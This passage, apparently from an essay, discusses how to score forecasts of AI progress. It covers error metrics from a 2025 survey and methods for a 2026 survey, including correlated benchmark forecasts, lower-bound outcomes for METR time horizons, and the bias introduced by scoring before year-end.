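| ME | −6.55 points (95% interval −26 to +13) |
| MAE | 10.1 points |
| Largest miss | −20 points, Cybench |
| Relative MAE | 0.33 with scores after o3, 0.25 with earlier scores |
| Average coverage | 79.8%, against a target of 80% |

The average coverage is almost exactly right, but the individual figures range from 70% to 87%, so readers need the rows above it to interpret it, just as they do for the ME. The number of tasks and the interval show how little four benchmarks can establish about bias. The largest miss is included for readers like the security team, who might otherwise see only the averages.

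The three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk levels belong on a separate line, with their Brier score of 0.26 and a note that the persuasion question was never resolved. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its risk categories, but the organisers later counted it as a yes. Without it, the Brier score would have been 0.14.

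### Scoring the 2026 survey

A new survey by AI Digest and AI Futures Project, which closed on 25 January 2026, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's uplift to research. The outcomes will not be final until after the end of the year, so a scorer can still fill in the forecasts, ranges and starting values without knowing which choices will make the respondents look more accurate. The scorer can express benchmark scores in percentage points as well as log-odds, and revenue and uplift in log ratios.

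The organisers should check the starting values now, since two of those in the 2025 survey were out of date. The starting value for uplift is an estimate, and if they later revise it, they should keep the original beside the new one.

A scorer should also note news that arrives during a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a separate survey that asked for the longest task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results. As with o3, a scorer should report errors separately for forecasts made before and after that date.

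Some of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 depend on one prediction, that the highest value on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be 169. That value implies about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, which she lowers to about 80% because she expects progress to slow near the top. For any benchmark in the index on which models still score well below the maximum, she forecasts the score that 169 implies. If the highest value turns out to be 160, these forecasts will probably all be too high, and scoring ten of them as separate tasks would count the same error ten times.

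Some outcomes may also be too large for the existing tests to measure. Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 is 24 hours, and she notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately. If METR can establish only that the horizon is at least 20 hours, a forecast of 15 hours was too low, but it is unclear whether a forecast of 24 hours was too low or too high. The scorer should record such an outcome as a lower limit, because recording it as exactly 20 hours would give the 24-hour forecast an error of +4 hours that the measurement doesn't support.

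Scoring the survey before the year ends would favour the conclusion that forecasts were too low. The best score on an unchanged benchmark can rise but can't fall, so an early result can prove that a forecast was too low, but a forecast can't be proved too high until 31 December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that by early March her time-horizon forecast already seemed clearly too low. If a scorer averaged only the forecasts that results had already exceeded, all of them would be too low, even if most of the others later proved too high.

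An interim report can avoid this by comparing every task with the value its forecast implied for that date. Cotra's forecast starts from a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so a horizon that doubled at a steady rate towards 24 hours would reach about 10.7 hours by mid-year. A horizon of 9 hours at that point would be behind her forecast, and one of 12 hours would be ahead of it. The scorer is assuming the path between the two dates, so these interim errors should stay out of the final table.
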